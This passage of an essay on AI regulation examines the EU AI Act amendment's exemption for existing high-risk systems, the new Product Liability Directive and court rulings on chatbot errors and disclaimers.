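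The amendment also clarifies that the exemption applies to a type and model, not to each copy. If a company first sells an applicant-ranking program in November 2027, it could still sell identical copies to private employers in 2035 without meeting the accuracy duty. A rival whose program came out in January 2028 would have to comply at once. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The American car standards of the 1960s were stricter on this point because every newly built car had to meet them, even if the model was old.

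The exemption can also discourage repairs. Suppose the exempt program wrongly rejects some good applicants, a redesign would cost €50,000, and the improved version would bring in €80,000 of extra sales. The company would normally make the change and gain €30,000. But if the redesign counts as a significant change, the company loses its exemption. If compliance then costs €100,000, the repair leaves it €70,000 worse off. A new company that has to comply anyway would build the better version. The two companies differ only in the date of their first sale, so this would be path dependence in the strict sense.

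How often this happens will depend on what regulators count as significant. Few AI companies can leave a product unchanged for years while rivals improve theirs, and replacing the underlying model might well end the exemption. The pressure to update should be weakest for specialised tools whose customers can't easily switch and whose errors harm people who don't choose the supplier, such as rejected applicants.

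### Why the EU postponed the duties

The official reasons for the delay are administrative. Technical standards for showing compliance, common specifications and guidance were all late, and many countries had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. According to the amendment's preamble, keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. The preamble does not give the number of systems already in use as a reason.

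The reasons given for two transitional rules do mention existing products. The preamble justifies the exemption for high-risk systems partly as a way to give providers enough time. Providers of generative AI systems that were on the market before August 2026 also got an extra four months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking the systems' output as artificial, so that they could adapt "without disrupting the market".

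The preamble therefore offers little support for the idea that a large installed base forced the delay. But preambles are worded diplomatically, and companies may have argued differently in private. Their submissions to the consultation would be a better test, particularly if the companies with the most products in use objected most. A delay caused by late paperwork can still have lasting effects, because every high-risk system released during it may qualify for the exemption.

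Not all critics wanted the duties sooner. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment delayed the duties without fixing this. If she is right about the burden, lawmakers may face the same pressure again in 2027, with more products on the market by then.

The same amendment shows that legislators can act quickly against products already in use. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable, repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Existing products got about four months' notice and no exemption. This harm was grave and easy to recognise, whereas people harmed by a slightly inaccurate hiring program may never find out.

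### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it explicitly includes software and AI systems. Older products remain under a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was covered. A substantially modified product counts as new, so a major update can bring an old AI system under the new rules, which also limits how long an early product can keep its advantage.

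Under the directive, courts judge a product by the safety people are *entitled* to expect, even if they have come to expect less. If every chatbot gave dangerous medical advice one time in 50, users might stop being surprised, but a court could still find that they were entitled to better. According to the preamble, a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. Contracts can't remove the liability either. Manufacturers may defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but that would hardly work for hallucinations, which AI companies describe in their own terms of use.

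The directive doesn't help with most of these errors, though. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data, but not a lost planning objection, a ruined reputation or a business's wasted money. In 2025 the European Commission also abandoned a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI, so national laws like the one applied in Munich still govern those claims.

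Courts will also have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is part of a product or only information, which the directive excludes. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave the horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and one reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could argue that the same reasoning applies to a harmful answer. The injured person could reply that the software itself is the product and that producing unsafe answers is a fault in how it works. The second argument seems to fit better with a law written to include AI, but no court has yet had the chance to rule on it.

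### Is the law hardening around early flaws?

Legal protection that depends on low expectations should weaken as products improve. Discussing *Walters* on the media-law blog Inforrm, Nataly Tedone argues that as people come to trust AI and use it for serious work, it becomes harder to claim that no reasonable reader would believe a false answer, whatever the disclaimer says. Under such a rule, legal protection changes as users' expectations rise or fall, which is roughly the opposite of lock-in.

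These cases also give vendors a legal reason to keep their warnings, however accurate the models become. Warnings helped OpenAI win in Georgia and the chatbot company win in Hangzhou, so a vendor that removed its warnings and promised accuracy would lose a defence that its competitors still had.

Courts and legislators still seem free to demand more. None of the rulings against AI users' claims held that companies may ignore an affordable fix, and the Munich court imposed responsibility for a product that was already very widely used. Europe's exemption for existing high-risk systems is the clearest example of a rule protecting early products because they were early. Its effect will be visible only after December 2027, when researchers can compare the error rates of exempt systems with those of new systems built for the same job.
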